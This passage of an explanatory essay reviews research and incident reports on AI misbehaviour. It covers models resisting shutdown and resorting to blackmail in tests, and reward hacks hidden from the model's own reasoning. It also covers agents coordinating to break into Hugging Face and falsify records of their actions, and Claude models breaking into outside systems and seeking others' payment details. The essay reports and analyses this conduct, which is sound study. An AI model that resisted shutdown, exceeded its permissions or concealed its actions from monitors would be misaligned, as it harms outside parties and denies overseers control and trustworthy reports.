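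Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This complicates the explanation that the model was just acting out a story, because it should then have been at least as willing to blackmail when it recognised the story as fiction. But a model that recognises a test may also switch to playing a well-behaved test-taker, so the result is inconclusive.

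We can infer little from the 96% figure about how often models would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately left few other ways to avoid replacement. The test does show that a model with access to private email can carry out a harmful plan when the context suggests one. A company would have to guard against that whether the cause was a goal or imitation.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

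Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested whether models would let someone switch them off. The researchers gave each model simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. If the model still answered later problems, the researchers counted it as resisting. In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers also instructed it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in seven.

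Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought the model resisted shutdown because its instructions conflicted. It had been told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them. When the researchers added that accepting the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

Palisade later ran the test on more models and concluded that resistance may be hard to eliminate in some leading systems and some situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

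A habit of finishing tasks is enough to explain most of these results, without a desire to survive. Developers reward models for completing work, so a model given conflicting instructions may lean towards finishing the task. This is only partly reassuring, since people who need to stop a system in a hurry may not give perfectly clear instructions. Palisade also reported that models resisted shutdown more often when told they would never run again. That fits a desire to survive better than a habit of finishing tasks, although a model imitating a character who fears death might do the same.

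Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling a model that if it shuts down, another copy will finish the problems. A model whose only goal is to get the problems solved would then have no reason to resist shutdown.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) looked for instrumental convergence more directly. It compared models trained mainly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human preferences. In one case, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of intermediate goal, but self-copying is also a familiar idea in writing about AI. The break-ins of 2026 provide a better test of resource-seeking, because nobody had designed those situations to provoke it.

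### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

An agent with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, whereas a system that merely loses track of what it is doing should fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

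Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100. One model answers 109, 110, 110, 110 and 111. Its average is 110, so its bias² is 100. Its variance is 0.4, which gives an error-incoherence of about 0.4%. Another model answers 85, 90, 100, 110 and 115. Its average is correct, so all of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 100%.

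The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of their error.

Harder questions take longer to answer, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained the link between length and incoherence. They divided the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. Software repairs showed the same pattern.

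Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the errors stayed about as scattered or became more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, much as Flint's square-root program does. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

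Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For ordinary mistakes, their results favour the view that language models are neither optimisers nor agents by default, because a model that gives a different wrong answer each time probably isn't trying to reach any of them.

The results provide less evidence about dangerous goals. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 50 to 5 and variance falls from 50 to 15, total error drops from 100 to 20, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. The tasks also had clear correct answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, that mistake will come to dominate as the model's other errors shrink. People who fear strong optimisation have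 this situation in mind.

Combining several attempts also reduces variance. Suppose a model has a bias² of 20 and a variance of 80. Averaging eight independent attempts cuts the variance to 10 and leaves the bias unchanged, so error-incoherence falls from 80% to 33%. An agent often can't do this in the real world, because it can't undo a harmful action and try again. But a group of agents that check one another's work might pursue a goal much more steadily than any one of them alone.

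### Training models to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media, and compared the models' behaviour before and after training.

| Setting | What the models gained | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
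| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became more deceptive even when their instructions explicitly told them to stay truthful.

The optimisation account explains this most simply. Some false claims please an audience, so training that favours whatever pleases the audience will favour some false claims, even if neither the model nor the developer aims to deceive anyone. This is a small-scale version of Christiano's worry that trial and error will favour persuasion over helping people make good decisions.

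The percentages are relative, so how serious a rise is depends on the starting rate. A rise of 188.6% would take disinformation from 2% of posts to about 5.8%, or from 20% to about 58%. Simulated customers and voters may also be easier to fool than real people, who can return a faulty product or remember a broken promise.

The experiment is better evidence about optimising for approval than about competition. A monopolist that trained a model on its sales figures might get the same deception. Competition matters because it gives companies a reason to train models this way and puts an honest company that refuses at a disadvantage.

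### A penalty for admitting shortcuts

Google found a related effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised *reward hacks*, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

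Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number of shortcuts grew as fast as the signs of them. It would have mentioned 89 of the 100 shortcuts at the start and 80 of 126 by the end. The number of mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only about a tenth, while the number of unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

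In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This is Goodhart's law applied to a measure of good behaviour. Reasoning that left out the shortcut scored better than reasoning that mentioned it, so training made the omission more common. The model need not have decided to hide anything, but the result is still bad for oversight, because people who read the model's reasoning would miss many more of its shortcuts.

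### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular weakness and retrieve hidden text. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve this way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system.

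METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. About 95% of the attackers ran on one unusually persistent model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

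The agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text within hours of setting up the board. But they expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the text the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had.

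METR used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. Many gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Looking for anything useful | 44 |
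| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

Agency explains this behaviour with fewer assumptions than the alternatives. The agents predicted what a checker would look for, then spent days on steps that were useful only if the prediction was right. They changed their plans when a step failed. Imitation may explain some of the language, such as when one agent asked whether another would accept "permadeath", but it does not explain days of successful technical work well.

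The goal, however, seems to have come from the task. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR reports no sign in their reasoning of a wider plan against people. Training probably explains why they pursued the goal so persistently, though METR did not examine how training had shaped the prototype's behaviour.

The agents also did things that a system concerned only with its own score would not do. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts, because the results might help others. One agent with a large computing budget left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but eventually agreed, reasoning that its chance of success might already be close to zero. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained the agents to cooperate in some situations, which may have carried over to this one.

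As a group, the agents resembled a firm more than a market. They used no prices, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled had received work that traced back to that agent. The agents also developed rules for ownership and vetoes, but they sometimes ignored these rules or left almost no time for objections.

The board partly fits Critch's idea of a process that doesn't depend on particular members. The board's founder handed its notes to an agent with a larger budget, and the work continued. But early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and the attack faded. All eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by then. We can't tell whether the group needed those coordinators or just more agents.

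In this incident, the agents also gained computers and login details that nobody had given them, as the agency account predicts. This supports the second of Thorstad's three claims, that capable agents will try to get resources, but not the third, that they will seek enough to disempower humanity. The agents sought access because it might help them pass a test.

After Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, some of the remaining agents only noted that their login details no longer worked, or waited for the details to work again. But agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems that day. OpenAI says they compromised more of its systems over the following week, which METR's investigation did not cover.

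Some agents tried to hide what they were doing. At least 20% showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. The false entries METR found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. This is still concealment from oversight, even though the check they were trying to evade didn't exist.

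The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions, so a misunderstanding of the task can't explain most of what happened. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. METR found such refusals very rare.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems in four incidents. Each took place during a hacking exercise in which the instructions said the model had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had left it connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models did not work with one another.

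In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic identified two faults. One is *recklessness*, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. The other is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded harmful software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation by rerunning the model from various points with altered evidence. Given clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only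 when the evidence was unambiguous.

These reruns are more informative than the model's own account. They apply the idea behind Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. By that test, Mythos 5 counts as an agent pursuing the goal of its exercise, but possible harm to outsiders seems to have had little influence on its choices.

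The other models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. In reruns with hints that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often.
- An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. In most reruns, though, it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

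In all four cases, narrow pursuit of a task is a simpler explanation than a hidden long-term goal. Imitation may also have contributed, since the instructions cast each model as a hacker in a fictional exercise. Imitation explains Opus 4.7's mistake quite well, but not why Mythos 5 continued as the fiction became less believable.

It is less clear that training rewarded the biased reasoning. Anthropic found examples of it during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training went on, though they should have if training directly rewarded them. The company couldn't trace the reasoning to a single cause, but more training on examples of good conduct reduced the problem.

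Mythos 5 also looked for money. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use other people's payment details and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and continued the exercise. This resembles Gallow's agent that fetches milk without first making itself more intelligent, in that the model sought a resource its task required and moved on once it found a free alternative.

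Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to test other models. In one exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. They always wrote first that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true, so the 30% figure may not predict what they would do to real systems.

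### How far we can trust accounts of motive

The explanations of both companies' incidents changed within weeks. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI at first described the agents as focused on stealing solutions. METR's investigation later found that most of them focused more on the scorer. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it thought its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

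Written reasoning is still the main evidence of a model's motives, but training can make it less honest, as Google's training run shows. The Hugging Face agents' reasoning may be more reliable than most, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. The agents showed no interest in disguising it, even while working out how to falsify the record of their actions. By contrast, when Anthropic tested an automated monitor on Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation and missed the incident.

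METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the records because there were over a thousand, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long. The same model had powered about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture.

We also can't tell from these incidents how often such behaviour happens. Anthropic found its first three cases by scanning about 141,000 records, and the fourth in a set of records that this scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious, but very few of those records can have combined a hacking task, weakened safeguards and an accidental internet connection. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the company's warning that its first three cases were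 isolated and not part of a controlled comparison. On the other hand, companies find only the incidents they look for, and METR has documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. The investigators would ask what the system was trying to do and how its training and the situation produced that motive. The Hugging Face investigation answered much of the first question but did not cover how training contributed.
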